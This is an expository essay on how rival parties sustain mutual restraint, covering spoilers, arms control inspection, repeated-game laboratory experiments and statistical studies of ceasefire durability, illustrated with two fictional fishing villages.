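The hardest party to identify is one that never meant to comply. Stedman would call it an inside spoiler, and in a prisoner's dilemma it is a player taking the temptation payoff. Such a party has an incentive to claim that it is afraid. A custodian could test this claim by offering protection that mainly a frightened party would value, such as peacekeepers around its barracks. If the party refuses and keeps its soldiers, fear is probably not its main motive, but a party that accepts may still only be buying time.

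Calling a group a "spoiler" can also put the blame in the wrong place. GSDRC's *Peace building and spoilers* summarises an article arguing that imposed or ill-conceived peace processes can encourage spoiling. If Norby and Sundby had closed the lake without consulting the hamlet at its northern end, the hamlet's nets might be evidence of a bad bargain. Where two states or firms restrain each other without a custodian, the party attacked has to diagnose the cause itself.

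### Why attacks work

*Sabotaging the Peace* (Kydd and Walter, 2002) uses a game-theoretic model to explain how extremists can wreck an agreement between more moderate groups. Each side is unsure whether the other will honour the agreement, and watches whether the other's leaders restrain their own extremists. It often can't see how hard those leaders are trying, so it judges mainly by whether attacks occur. An attack lowers its trust, and if trust falls far enough, it abandons the agreement.

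Applying this model to the lake shows when an attack will succeed. In the assurance game, Norby will rest only if it puts the chance that Sundby is sincere above one half. Suppose the trader always tries to plant a net, and Sundby's council tries to stop him only if it is sincere. When it tries, a strong council succeeds 80% of the time and a weak one 10% of the time. The table shows how a planted net would change Norby's trust.

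| Trust before the net | Trust afterwards, strong council | Trust afterwards, weak council |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 23% | 57% |
| 70% | 32% | 68% |
| 90% | 64% | 89% |

With a strong council, one net ends the bargain if Norby's trust was between 50% and 83%. Below 50%, Norby would not have agreed to rest, so the trader would have nothing to spoil. Above 83%, the bargain survives one net, but two nets would reduce trust from 90% to about 26%. With a weak council, one net ends the bargain only if trust was between 50% and 53%, because Norby already expected the council to fail.

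A reputation for strength can hurt moderates. *Sabotaging the Peace* concludes that extremists are most likely to succeed when the other side believes the moderates are strong enough to control them. Kydd and Walter applied this to the Oslo peace process between Israel and the Palestinians in their 2006 article *The Strategies of Terrorism*. After Yasser Arafat won the 1996 Palestinian election, Israelis saw him as a popular and powerful leader. When Hamas attacks continued, many inferred that he could stop them and had chosen not to.

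The timing of the attacks also fits the model. Hamas attacked around the ratification and implementation of accords, and stepped up its attacks before the Israeli elections of 1996 and 2001, when the more conciliatory Labor party was in office. But Kydd and Walter also describe Hamas and Fatah, Arafat's party, as a classic case of outbidding, in which rival groups use violence to show their own public that they are more committed. Prominent attacks around an accord could serve either purpose, so we cannot conclude from their timing alone that Hamas aimed to make Israelis distrust Arafat.

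The model also makes weakness look more useful than it often is. Norby may not blame a weak council for the trader's nets, but it still loses the perch. If the trader takes enough perch, Norby has little reason to keep resting, even if Sundby is sincere. A government that makes concessions in return for quiet has the same problem if its partner cannot deliver it.

Norby could protect its trust in Sundby from the spoiler by overlooking any net that might be the trader's, but Sundby could then set its own nets and blame him. For much the same reason, Green and Porter's cartel had to punish low prices even when every firm knew that nobody had cheated. Norby would do better to find out how Sundby's council is trying to stop the trader, perhaps by sending an observer out on its patrol boats. If that observer sees the council chasing the trader every night, a net that gets through is much weaker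 evidence of bad faith. Kydd and Walter similarly recommend third-party monitoring, and third-party enforcement where it is available.

Data from civil wars suggest that spoilers often fail. According to Mack, when just two warring parties sign a peace agreement, they rarely return to war with each other, even with spoilers present. This could partly be a selection effect, since parties that trust each other more are more likely to sign. Mack also reports that in 10 of 11 agreements that collapsed between 1989 and 2004, the annual death toll was lower after the war restarted than before the agreement. But the Rwandan genocide killed far more people than the war that the 1993 agreement was meant to end, which had killed about 10,000 in three years.

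### When inspection gives away too much

Sundby may have good reasons to keep Norby's inspectors off its boats. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that inspections close enough to prove compliance can also reveal military weaknesses, and that this prevents agreements that would leave both sides better off.

Their basic model has two states, A and B. B might arm, and A wants to prevent it. In each period, A either takes a costly action, such as attacking or building up its own forces, or offers B a settlement of their disputes. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring. If B accepts the offer, it also decides whether to invest in arms. The investment costs *k* and succeeds with probability *s*. If B invests, A detects the attempt with probability *m*, which is higher when B is open to monitoring. In an arms control deal, A offers B better terms as long as A does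 not catch B arming.

Suppose first that B stays closed, so that A has to rely on its own spies and satellites. With *d* as the discount factor, a deal is then possible if

*d*[*s* + *m*(1 − *s*)]*V* ≥ *dsG* − *k*.

The right side is B's expected gain from arming in secret, where *G* is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than if A caught and punished it. The left side is B's expected loss of the reward for complying, either because the arming succeeds and becomes visible or because A detects it first. The most A can offer as that reward is *V*, the value the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war. Better monitoring makes the left side larger. If A's own intelligence is too poor to satisfy the condition, B has to open itself to monitoring, and a second condition then applies: what A learns must not make attacking or outbuilding B more attractive than keeping the deal.

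The lake example shows how these two conditions can conflict. Suppose Norby's inspectors would discover secret netting by Sundby with probability *h* each season, and both villages would then fish every spring from then on. With *d* at 0.9, Sundby could expect (5 + 9*h*)/(0.1 + 0.9*h*) from cheating and 30 from resting, so it will comply if *h* is at least one ninth, or about 11%. But the inspectors also learn how Sundby moors and guards its boats, and Norby could use this to cripple the fleet. Suppose doing so would be worth 10 + 100*h* to Norby, where 10 is the value of both villages fishing every spring. Norby will then keep the bargain only if *h* is at most 20%.

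Any level of inspection between 11% and 20% will satisfy both villages. But if the inspectors learned twice as much about the boats, so that crippling the fleet would be worth 10 + 200*h*, the upper limit would fall to 10%. No level would then satisfy both villages, although both would still prefer resting to fishing every spring.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspection revealed nothing of military value, some level of monitoring would always make a deal possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, A would learn of a violation at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal, so signing would not put it at a military disadvantage. This is consistent with the earlier trawler result, where no amount of patience would prevent a quick enough breakout, because the villages compared restraint with mutual fishing, whereas A would face B's arms build-up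 even if it never signed. The argument is weaker if restraint erodes A's ability to respond, as when a village lets its nets rot during a long closure and can't fish the day after it discovers a violation.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking example. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, yet it obstructed the most intrusive UN inspections because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. In 2002 American intelligence concluded, mostly by presumption, that the programmes continued. Iraq had hidden them well before, so analysts did not expect to find direct evidence. The United States invaded the following year. But Iraq also planned to resume the programmes once sanctions ended, so fear of spying may not have been its only reason for obstructing inspections.

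Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France wanted them to be sure of Germany's inferiority. The most successful agreement of the period limited only large warships, which each side could count through espionage. During the Cold War, the superpowers likewise mostly limited weapons they could monitor without inspections. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in the three settings they study account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. This figure measures the size of the races and gives little indication of how much of that spending safer inspections would have prevented.

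An analysis in War on the Rocks found that arms control has been possible in both tense and calmer periods. This fits the model, in which good enough monitoring makes trust unnecessary. But the model has no false alarms and treats each state as a single player, so a planted net would be a problem even for villages that had agreed on the right level of inspection.

### Technology with civilian and military uses

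Inspection has to be more intrusive when a forbidden activity looks like a permitted one. This can happen with dual-use technologies, which serve both civilian and military purposes. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit without inspections than cyber weapons of similar power, because warships are large and easy to tell apart from civilian vessels. An inspector checking for a cyber weapon might have to search a computer that also holds unrelated secrets.

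A technology is also harder to inspect when it has spread widely through the economy. If only four yards can build a warship, inspectors can visit them all, but if thousands of firms and military bases use the same equipment for ordinary work, inspectors need access to many more sites, and each may contain secrets unrelated to the agreement. So a technology can be hard to limit because its forbidden uses are hard to recognise, because checking for them exposes too much, or for both reasons.

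The parties can sometimes avoid this problem by limiting a different stage of production. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the fissile material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning it into weapons. Producing the material is slow and takes place in a few large plants that are hard to disguise, and some of the same kinds of plant supply civilian power. Building the weapon is quicker and needs less space, and a state could pass off some of the work as testing conventional explosives, so inspectors might have to search many military bases. How easily a limit on a technology can be verified can therefore depend on which stage it covers, although a limit on an early stage may also restrict civilian work that the parties value.

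Civilian ownership can make inspection easier. Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to pose fewer security risks where private firms with no military role own the relevant sites and a free press already reports on the country's affairs. Such firms may still object to showing inspectors their trade secrets, but the model leaves this out.

The parties can also reduce the need for inspection by permitting a small amount of the restrained activity. A limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less intrusive monitoring than a complete ban, because a few weapons hidden by one state would matter much less to a rival that has 100 of its own.

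## Laboratory experiments on reciprocity, errors and uncertain thresholds

In the laboratory, experimenters can set the discount factor, which nobody can look up for a government. In the usual design, two people at linked computers play a prisoner's dilemma for money. After each round, the computer continues or ends the match with a probability that everyone knows, so a 90% chance of another round stands in for a discount factor of 0.9. When a match ends, the players start a new one with different partners, and many play ten or more matches in a session.

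### The chance of another round and the cost of being cheated

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools data from 15 papers of this kind, covering 2,415 players and 157,170 choices. It uses the data to estimate how many people would cooperate in the first round of a match under the payoffs of a 1978 experiment.

| Chance of another round | First match | Seventh match | Fifteenth match |
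|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

A longer future made only a modest difference in the first match but a very large one by the fifteenth. People apparently need practice before the future has much effect on what they do. This makes the result hard to apply to two governments that will negotiate one pact and cannot rehearse it.

The lake's threshold of 0.5 is the point where mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium, and the experiments confirm that such thresholds affect cooperation. By the fifteenth match, 53% of players cooperated in the first round of games above the threshold, compared with 17% in games below it. Nearly half still defected immediately in games where cooperation could have lasted.

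Much of the remaining difference comes from the loss a player suffers by cooperating with someone who defects. This loss does not appear in the threshold formula, which assumes that Norby is sure Sundby will follow the conditional policy. Suppose Norby instead thinks it equally likely that Sundby will follow that policy or fish every spring. With *S* for the sucker payoff, resting is then the better choice if

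*d* ≥ (*T* − *R* + *P* − *S*)/(*T* − *S*),

which is 0.6 on the lake. A higher *d* lowers the confidence Norby needs in Sundby, from 50% when *d* is 0.6 to 20% at 0.75 and about 6% at 0.9.

Clearing this second threshold also didn't guarantee cooperation, but it helped. By the fifteenth match, 63% of players cooperated in games above it, compared with 20% in games below it. Cooperation rates were high only in games that cleared it easily. In one game with a 7/8 chance of another round, the loss from being cheated was a third of the value of mutual cooperation, and 86% of players opened the seventh match by cooperating. In another game with the same chance of continuing and a slightly larger temptation to cheat, the loss was three and a half times the value of mutual cooperation, and only about a third of players cooperated. These results give some support to Jervis's view that fear of loss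 drives states apart, although players in a laboratory have little to fear.

Players also carried their experience with one partner over to the next. They were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with a new partner if their previous one had opened by cooperating.

Theory predicts that when players know which round is the last, cooperation unravels all the way back to the first round. Such complete unravelling is less common in experiments than a collapse near the end, which Dal Bó and Fréchette regard as typical of games with a known last round. The evidence on whether a known end reduces cooperation overall is mixed. One experiment found more cooperation when matches ended at random than when they had a fixed length with the same average. Another, on contributions to a common fund, found no more cooperation under random endings, but contributions fell further by the last round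 when players knew which round it was.

### Play with errors

In the pooled experiments, players saw each other's moves perfectly. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) added noise. After each round, its 384 players at Harvard had a 7/8 chance of playing another. A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the treatment. In the main treatments, the computer reversed one choice in eight. Players learned when it had reversed their own choice, but they saw only the resulting move from their partner, so they could not tell whether a defection was deliberate.

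When cooperation gave the partner 3 points, always defecting was the only equilibrium, and players cooperated 32% of the time in their last four matches. They cooperated 49% of the time when the benefit was 4 points and about 60% when it was 5 or 8.

With the benefit fixed at 8, players cooperated 78% of the time without errors, 82% when the computer reversed one choice in 16, and 59% when it reversed one in eight. Rare errors therefore did not measurably reduce cooperation, partly because players adjusted to them. After a partner's first defection, 42% of players kept cooperating when there were no errors, and 77% did when one choice in 16 was reversed. Many told the experimenters afterwards that they had taken a first defection for a mistake and had started defecting only after two or three.

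Fudenberg and colleagues estimated which rules people were using, then simulated what each rule would earn against that mix. The table gives expected points per match for four of the rules.

| Rule | Benefit of 3 | Benefit of 4 | Benefit of 5 | Benefit of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.7 | 8.5 | 11.3 | 21.0 |
| Grim trigger | 3.0 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 24.0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.4 | 8.7 | 14.6 | 29.0 |
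| Tit-for-two-tats | 1.5 | 8.7 | 14.7 | 29.7 |

When the benefit of cooperation was low, tit-for-two-tats earned less than half as much as constant defection. When the benefit was high, permanent punishment reduced earnings considerably. But even at the highest benefit, tit-for-two-tats earned only about 2% more than plain tit-for-tat, a far smaller advantage than Molander's theory of noise would suggest. This is probably because the matches averaged eight rounds and most partners were lenient enough to end a cycle of retaliation before it reduced earnings much.

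The simulations also showed that a player who defected once at the start and then followed tit-for-two-tats would have done slightly better still. Almost nobody tried this. More players defected all the time, an estimated 23% when the benefit was 8, although this earned them about 29% less than the best rule in use. Some of them hardly ever cooperated, so they had little chance to learn what cooperation would have earned them.

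### What each side can see

In the Harvard game, both players saw the same record of moves. Theorists have found it hard to explain how restraint could survive when each side has only its own reports of the other's moves. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) compared three monitoring arrangements among 206 players at New York University, with a 90% chance of another round. Mutual cooperation gave each player 42.2 points on average and mutual defection 19.8, while a lone defector got 50.2 and the partner 11.8.

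In the first arrangement, players saw each other's choices. In the second, each player got a report of the other's choice that was wrong one time in ten, and both players could see both reports, so Norby would know whenever Sundby had been wrongly told that Norby was fishing. In the third, each player saw only the report about the other and did not know what the other had been told.

Over the last four matches, players cooperated 46% of the time with perfect information, 58% with shared reports and 46% with private ones. Despite the theoretical difficulty, private reports did not detectably reduce cooperation compared with perfect information. Players coped by changing their rules. The main cooperative rules called for punishing a first defection when information was perfect, but all called for overlooking one when reports were noisy, whether shared or private. Players with shared reports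 also returned to cooperation faster after a punishment than players with private ones.

This gives only weak support to the idea that a joint monitoring body helps by giving both sides the same information, because the 12-point gap between shared and private reports was not statistically significant. Cooperation was significantly higher with noisy shared reports than with perfect information, perhaps because a player who is certain of a violation feels bound to respond to it. This pattern is not general, since cooperation fell as noise increased in an earlier experiment with a different kind of signal.

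Parties with private reports could also tell each other what they have seen. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025) describe a theoretical result that announcing these reports before every round can sustain cooperation. The result requires the two sides' reports to agree more closely when both are behaving the same way, so that a mismatch is a sign that somebody has defected.

Aoyagi and colleagues cite experiments in which players changed partners every round within a fixed group and saw only what their own partner did. Cooperation survived only in very small groups, although in theory the fear that one defection would spread through the whole group could have kept everyone cooperating. A pact among a dozen parties may therefore need some way for each to learn how the others are treating one another.

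### Claiming it was an accident

Norby can claim that its deckhand got the date wrong. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, tested whether such claims help sustain cooperation. Their 312 players at Nottingham faced the same chance of continuing and the same one-in-eight error rate as in the Harvard game, with a benefit of either 3 or 4 points. In half of the sessions, each player also sent a message in every round stating which move they had chosen. The computer always delivered the messages accurately, but players could lie.

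When the benefit was 4, messages raised cooperation in the first round from 47% to 60%. When it was 3, messages lowered cooperation from 39% to 28%, though the drop was only marginally significant. Messages seem to help people who already have a reason to cooperate, and may make others more suspicious.

Messages were free to send and most were true, but most claims that a defection was accidental were false. When a player's move came out as a defection and the message said the player had meant to cooperate, the claim was true only 24% of the time with the higher benefit and 8% with the lower. Partners still gave these claims some weight. With the higher benefit, a player whose partner had cooperated and then defected went on cooperating 52% of the time if the partner claimed an accident, and 29% if the partner admitted that it was deliberate. After a second claim of accident in a row, the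 52% fell to 16%.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Some restraint is meant to prevent a catastrophe. For example, if the lake's perch fell below a certain number, the stock might never recover. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found that groups who knew where such a threshold was almost always avoided crossing it, even if they did not know how bad crossing it would be. Cooperation collapsed when groups were unsure where the threshold was.

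Their follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), measured how much uncertainty about the threshold it takes to undermine cooperation. The players were 500 students in Magdeburg, in groups of ten, with ten groups in each treatment. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, every member lost €15. Players first made non-binding announcements of how much they would contribute, then all bought their chips at the same time. The computer drew the exact threshold only afterwards, with every value in the range equally likely.

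| Threshold, in chips | Groups that made themselves safe | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None | 18% |

In the second row, the six groups that fell short had at least a 30% chance of escaping. In the third and fourth rows, every group suffered the catastrophe. With the widest range, one group reduced its risk by 7%, and the other nine had no chance of escaping.

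The collapse occurred where the payoffs implied it would. Once a group's total is inside the range, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one divided by the width of the range. If the range is 10 chips wide, a chip that costs €1 is worth €1.55 to its buyer, which is 10% of €15 plus the €0.05 the chip returns. If the range is 20 chips wide, the chip is worth only €0.80 to its buyer, who does better to keep the euro, even though the chip is worth €8 to the group as a whole. The break-even width is 15.8 chips. The players are in an assurance game when the range is narrower than that and in a prisoner's dilemma when it is wider.

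*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* cites evidence that people contribute more when they know a threshold exists, even if they don't know where it is, than when they face only gradual harm. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that some experiments found worse outcomes when players did not even know the odds, while others found no significant effect.

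### An uncertain threshold is not an unclear trigger

These results concern uncertainty about a natural threshold, which is a different problem from a vague agreement. Neither council knows the number of perch at which the stock collapses, and they can learn it only by studying the fish, not by negotiating. An unclear trigger is a gap in the agreement, like the councils' silence about eel nets, and they could close it quickly if they could agree on the wording.

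An uncertain threshold makes each party's restraint seem less likely to matter, so parties restrain themselves too little. An unclear trigger leads them to argue over whether someone has already broken the deal. A rule like "no netting when the stock is close to collapse" would have both problems.

Parties can adopt a precise trigger even when the danger is uncertain. Barrett and Dannenberg's players could all have agreed on 160 chips. But the threat of catastrophe would no longer keep them to that figure, because each player would gain by buying slightly fewer chips. The parties would have to enforce it themselves. Barrett and Dannenberg cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, which used trade restrictions for this purpose.

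None of these experiments tested an unclear trigger. The players chose between two buttons or decided how many chips to buy, so nobody could argue about what counted as defecting.

### "I will if you will"

Players in the Magdeburg game could break their pledges without penalty. Pledges could instead be binding, but only if enough other people make them too. If the threshold is somewhere between 140 and 160 chips, each of the ten players could commit to spending €7 on 16 chips, provided that the other nine do the same. Without the condition, a player who secretly left out the six expensive chips would save €6 and expect to lose only €4.80. With the condition, leaving them out would cancel everyone's purchase and cause the €15 loss.

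Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), in *The binary conditional contribution mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, tested a rule that let each player offer to contribute if at least a certain number of people, chosen by that player, contributed in total. Groups contributed more under this rule than when people simply decided for themselves whether to give. But because players can choose the number, a holdout may hope that the others will settle for nine contributors instead of ten.

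*Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021) examines what parties should bargain over. Its players differed in what cooperation cost them and what they gained from it. Groups cooperated more when they negotiated a single commitment that applied equally to everyone than when they negotiated individual commitments or a common one tailored to each member's circumstances. A uniform commitment is cruder, but it leaves each party less room to bargain for a lighter share.

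In a mechanism like Reischmann and Oechssler's, the computer carries out an offer as soon as its condition is met, so nobody can promise to contribute and then keep the money. Norby and Sundby would need something similar, perhaps a neutral party that locks up both fleets' nets for six weeks. Without one, "I will if you will" is only another pledge, and they would again have to monitor each other.

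### From the laboratory to the lake

The experiments are more consistent on what raises or lowers cooperation than on how much cooperation to expect. With a benefit of 4 points and no messages, players at Nottingham cooperated 33% of the time, well below the rate at Harvard in the same game. Arechar and colleagues suspect that differences in the participants or the match lengths explain the gap, since a replication at Caltech that used the Harvard lengths gave almost exactly the original result. Switching from one group of university participants to another was apparently enough to change the rate considerably, and ministers and generals may differ from both groups.

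The players were also individuals acting for themselves, with no council to consult and no spoilers to contend with. At Harvard they took 1.3 seconds on average to decide. They saw the outcome as soon as each round ended, so we can learn little about detection lags from these experiments. They also usually knew the error rate. Real parties have to guess it, and a wrong guess could make them too lenient or not lenient enough.

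Above all, no player could gain a lasting lead. In the repeated games, a player who defected gained the temptation payoff for one round before the partner could respond. Even the catastrophe in the Magdeburg experiment cost each player only €15, and each had a €20 reserve so that nobody would leave out of pocket. A Harvard player who cooperated with a defector lost 2 points, or about seven cents, and would soon have a new partner.

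## Statistical studies of ceasefires

The parties to a ceasefire can lose far more than seven cents, and they can't change partners after a bad match. Researchers can't assign ceasefires to wars at random, so they use records of many ceasefires to compare those that lasted with those that did not.

*Introducing the ETH/PRIO Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset* (Clayton, Nygård and colleagues, 2022) lists 2,202 ceasefires from 1989 to 2020, in 109 civil conflicts across 66 countries. It counts a ceasefire if at least one party declares, in writing or orally, that it will stop violence from a stated time. A promise to reduce violence doesn't count. According to *Understanding Ceasefires*, about a third of ongoing civil conflicts have at least one ceasefire in any given year.

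The list includes pledges by one side alone, so some entries are not conditional mutual restraint. In the same data, about 70% of ceasefires have no provisions for monitoring. The share may well be lower among ceasefires that both sides negotiated, because a government that announces a holiday truce without consulting the rebels has nobody to negotiate monitoring with.

### Measuring how long a ceasefire lasts

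Suppose a researcher follows 100 lakes like Norby's for ten years, and 40 of the bargains are still in force when she stops. If she averages the durations of only the 60 that ended, she leaves out the most durable ones. If she records the other 40 as ten-year bargains, she understates how long they last. Survival analysis avoids both mistakes by calculating, for each month, what share of the bargains in force at the start ended during that month. A bargain that outlasts the study counts as surviving every month she observed it.

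The monthly risk of ending is called the hazard. If it is 10% for bargains without an inspector and 5% for bargains with one, the hazard ratio is 0.5. After a year, about 28% of the first group and 54% of the second would still be in force.

Two of the civil war studies below use a Cox model, which estimates a hazard ratio for each feature while holding the other measured features constant. The risk can rise or fall over time, but the model assumes that the ratio stays the same. For example, if inspectors halve the risk in the first month, the model assumes they also halve it in the fifth year. Researchers usually report a coefficient, and raising the number *e* (about 2.718) to that power gives the hazard ratio. A coefficient of zero means no difference, and a negative coefficient means that ceasefires with the feature last longer.

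Researchers also have to decide what counts as the end of a ceasefire. Sticher's (2021) doctoral thesis, *Ceasefires as bargaining instruments in intrastate conflicts*, lists every recorded battle death between the Colombian government and the FARC rebels from 12 July 2015 to 30 November 2016, the last stage of their peace talks. Five people died in four incidents. The first soldier died on 21 July. Two more died while the army was searching or patrolling an area, and Sticher thinks local fighters were probably reacting to its presence. The last two killed were FARC fighters. Their chief negotiator said they were on their way to a demobilisation zone, but the army said they were 69 kilometres from one and engaged in crime.

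Restraint in Colombia failed within ten days if one death is enough to end a ceasefire, but lasted until the peace agreement if it takes 25. Researchers who set a low death threshold count a local clash as a collapse, while those who set a high one can miss that both sides have stopped respecting a ceasefire if few people have died.

### Peace between states

Fortna used survival analysis to study how long peace lasted after ceasefires in wars between states from 1946 to 1997. She argued that an agreement can help peace last by changing the parties' incentives, reducing their uncertainty about each other's intentions, and managing accidents. Peace lasted longer where the parties had created a demilitarised zone, obtained an explicit guarantee from a third party, accepted peacekeepers, or set up a joint commission to resolve disputes.

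These measures correspond to several conditions in the repeated-game models. A demilitarised zone gives the defender more time to respond, since an attacker has to cross it first, and it keeps patrols apart, so they are less likely to start shooting by mistake. A guarantee increases what an attacker stands to lose. A joint commission gives officers somewhere to take a disputed incident before anyone retaliates. The publisher's summary of Fortna's book *Peace Time* describes the reduction in the risk of another war as marked.

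Belligerents might make strong agreements mainly when peace is already likely, so Fortna controlled for how decisively the war had ended, how deadly it had been, the two sides' relative strength and other factors that affect the prospects for peace. Strong agreements were still associated with more lasting peace. She also found that belligerents tend to make strong agreements where peace is hardest to keep. If so, a simple comparison of strong and weak agreements would understate the benefit of strong ones, as it did on the imaginary lakes where only feuding villages hired inspectors.

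This is a good answer to the claim that states sign strong agreements only when peace is easy. But even in a hard case, two governments that privately want no more war would be unusually willing to accept a demilitarised zone, and might have kept the peace without one.

### Ceasefires in civil wars

*The logic of ceasefires in civil war* (Clayton and Sticher, 2021) studies written ceasefires between 1990 and 2019. Its main analysis excludes unilateral and purely local ones. It compares cessations of hostilities, which are only promises to stop fighting, with preliminary ceasefires, which have compliance mechanisms, and definitive ceasefires, which provide for demobilisation and address the dispute behind the war.

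In the main comparison of 190 ceasefires, a ceasefire counts as over once battle deaths reach 25 or the parties start a new one. The last column of the table uses a stricter threshold of one death.

| Class | Coefficient | Hazard ratio | Over within three months, if one death ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cessation of hostilities | Baseline | 1 | Almost 70% |
| Preliminary | −0.743 | 0.48 | 50% |
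| Definitive | −1.224 | 0.29 | 30% |

If a bare cessation had a 10% chance of ending each month, the monthly chance would be about 4.8% for a preliminary ceasefire and 2.9% for a definitive one, based on these ratios. After a year, 28% of the bare cessations, 55% of the preliminary ceasefires and 70% of the definitive ones would still be in force.

The pattern held up in many checks. Sticher reports that it remained when time-limited ceasefires were excluded, so it wasn't just the result of bare cessations meant to last only through a holiday or an aid delivery. It also remained when no ceasefire was followed for longer than a year, so a few very long-lived agreements weren't responsible either.

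In a check that counted only violence as failure, the number of endings fell from 147 to 73, because in about half of the original endings the parties had replaced one ceasefire with another, which can be a sign of progress. Preliminary and definitive ceasefires still outlasted bare cessations, with hazard ratios of 0.50 and 0.43, but the difference between the two was no longer statistically significant. Sticher argues that this check is biased against definitive ceasefires, because a successful preliminary ceasefire almost always gives way to a definitive one and so leaves the count before it can fail.

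The text of a definitive ceasefire probably explains only part of its durability. Parties sign one when they are close to settling the war and have less left to fight about. Clayton and Sticher attribute the effect both to the provisions and to the parties' reasons for choosing them. Comparing bare with preliminary ceasefires is more useful for judging compliance mechanisms, because neither type settles the dispute. The parties' aims could still affect that comparison, since two sides that want only a short pause have little reason to set up a commission.

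The more detailed kinds are also less common. *Does Violence End* (Yamada, 2026), a student paper from the University of Toronto, classified 1,890 ceasefire agreements that took effect between particular pairs of parties. Of these, 75% were bare cessations, 18% had compliance mechanisms and about 6% were definitive.

What a war is fought over seems to affect whether a truce can last without a settlement. *Understanding Ceasefires* summarises a study by Hanson of long truces in which neither side made concessions on the underlying dispute. He found them in more than a third of separatist conflicts since 1989, but rarely in wars over control of the central government. Separatists usually fight in a limited area and don't seek to replace the government, so each side can keep to its own territory. Clayton and Sticher did not find that ceasefires ended sooner in wars over the government, and their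 estimates lean slightly the other way. Both results can be true, because Hanson measured how often these long truces arise, while Clayton and Sticher measured how long written ceasefires last after signing.

### Monitors and peacekeepers

Clayton and Sticher also estimated the effect of monitoring separately for definitive ceasefires and for other ceasefires. The ratios below, calculated from the coefficients in Sticher's thesis, compare each combination of these two features with a ceasefire that is neither definitive nor monitored.

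| | No monitoring provision | Monitoring provision |
|---|---|---|
| **Not definitive** | 1 | 0.44 |
| **Definitive** | 0.17 | 0.30 |

Non-definitive ceasefires with monitoring had less than half the risk of ending of those without it, while definitive ceasefires with monitoring had about 1.8 times the risk of those without it. Sticher suspects a selection effect. A definitive ceasefire is usually part of a wider peace agreement, whose general committee can oversee it, so the parties may write separate monitoring into the ceasefire only when they expect trouble.

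That explanation is plausible, but selection could also account for the favourable number. A party that intends to break a preliminary ceasefire has good reason to refuse monitors, so monitored ceasefires may have involved more parties that were sincere from the start. The data are consistent with monitoring being useful before a settlement, but they can't show how much of the difference was due to the monitors.

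Clayton and Sticher found no detectable effect of peacekeepers in their main comparison (hazard ratio 1.04), which seems to conflict with Fortna's finding that peacekeepers make peace after civil wars more stable. The way they counted endings may explain part of the difference. In the main analysis, they counted a move from a preliminary ceasefire to a definitive one as an ending, even if peacekeepers had helped bring it about. When only violence counted as failure, the ratio fell to about 0.82, which is in the direction Fortna would expect, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. In a separate check that used the main analysis's definition of an ending, larger peacekeeping forces were associated with a lower risk of ending. The presence of a mission may be too crude a measure, since it treats a few dozen observers the same as a force of thousands.

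Monitors may also cause some violations. A party that wants to show its resolve can fire where monitors will see it and report it to the other side, which may be less risky than attacking directly. It can stage small incidents to keep monitors away from its heavy weapons. It can also violate the ceasefire to learn what monitors can detect and whether anyone will penalize it. On the lake, a Sundby skipper might set one net to find out whether Norby's lookout is awake.

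Some parties run these tests for less hostile reasons. A commander who doubts that the monitors could catch the other side may test whether they can catch his own troops. Reports from Sri Lanka and Ukraine suggest that ceasefires have been broken for reasons like these, but nobody knows how often. If parties do test monitors, a rise in minor violations soon after monitors arrive need not mean that the ceasefire is failing. Testing also gives monitors a reason to report promptly and accurately from the start, because a violator who goes undetected learns that a larger violation might succeed.

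### Clauses that leave the terms open

Koremenos treated fixed durations as insurance against an uncertain future. Other scholars of international law and trade have similarly defended clauses that let parties adjust an agreement when circumstances change. Park (2023) argued in *Does flexibility promote the implementation of civil war cease-fire agreements?* that such clauses do harm in civil wars.

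She examined 50 ceasefire agreements from 1989 to 2008 and gave each a flexibility score from 0 to 5. An agreement scored a point for each of the following:

- a clause allowing amendments on a specific issue, such as the line separating the forces
- a clause allowing amendments to the whole agreement
- a plan for further talks on the matters it covers
- a plan for negotiations on other matters
- the absence of a statement that it is binding

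Park then searched news reports for the first fighting by a signatory's forces. She ignored accusations by one side unless a non-combatant or another party confirmed them.

Each additional point raised the risk of violation by 32% when measured from the day of signing, and by 46% when measured from the day the agreement took effect. Only the second estimate is statistically significant by the usual standard. Three additional points would raise the risk by 130% on the first measure and 209% on the second.

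Park argues that flexibility suits parties who will keep dealing with each other after a lapse. A rebel group that has handed over its weapons may not survive the government's first violation, so the promise of later cooperation means little to it. In repeated-game terms, its response window is too short. Planned talks also give each side a reason to gain ground beforehand.

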